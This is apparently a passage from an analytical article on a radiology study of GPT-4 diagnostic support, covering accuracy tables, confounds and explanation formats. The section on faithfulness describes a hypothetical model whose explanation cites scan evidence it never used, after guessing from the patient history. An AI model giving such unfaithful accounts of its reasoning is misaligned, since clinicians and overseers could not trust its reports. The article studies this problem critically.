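| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Five possible diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

The other 24 radiologists had no AI. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than those who saw five diagnoses (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues report that after they adjusted for experience and skills, the advantage over the diagnosis-only group was 7.0 points and no longer statistically significant.

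The groups also received different diagnoses, because GPT-4 was right on 16 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and on 15 when it didn't. Each case counts for five points. If nobody solved that extra case when shown a wrong diagnosis and 90% solved it when shown the right one, this difference alone would add 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues addressed this in two ways. The reasoning group still did better after they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. But its advantage was no longer significant when they kept only cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with five diagnoses, 89.6% with a diagnosis only and 77.6% without AI. They point out that this restriction excludes cases where AI support made the most difference. The percentages are also consistent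 with a subset of only eight cases, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit.

They suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. It may have helped compared with the list of five diagnoses, but radiologists who saw only a diagnosis accepted wrong ones about as rarely as those who saw reasoning. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with reasoning and 25.0% to 30.6% with a diagnosis alone, and they accepted a wrong first diagnosis from the list in 63% to 80%. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists who saw reasoning accepted it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was wrong. These rates come from different cases, but they give little sign that radiologists were checking each step.

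### Why a helpful explanation need not be faithful

The experiment did not test what GPT-4 relied on, so even a clear improvement in diagnosis would not show that its reasoning was faithful. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision, and that such explanations do little to help verify its reasoning.

One of their simpler cases was hepatic echinococcosis, in which a tapeworm forms cysts in the liver. Suppose a model guesses this diagnosis because the description mentions that the patient keeps sheep, and then writes that the scan shows small cysts inside a larger one. The radiologist looks again, sees the small cysts and makes the correct diagnosis. The explanation helped the radiologist notice real evidence, even though the model never used that evidence.

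Suppose the model instead writes that it chose the diagnosis because the patient keeps sheep. This explanation is faithful, but the radiologist may find it unconvincing and reject a correct diagnosis. It could still help the hospital, which would learn that the model had not used the scan and might fail on a patient with a less typical history.

An explanation can also raise accuracy just by persuading people to follow the model. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. When a model is right more often than its users, following it more often, whether it is right or wrong, will tend to improve their average score. The same explanation would do harm if the model were right less often than its users.

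A further experiment could separate these effects by giving every group the same diagnoses. One group would see the model's own reasoning, and another would see an equally long explanation written by someone who knew only the case and the diagnosis. If both groups improved equally, the benefit would not depend on how the model reached its answer.
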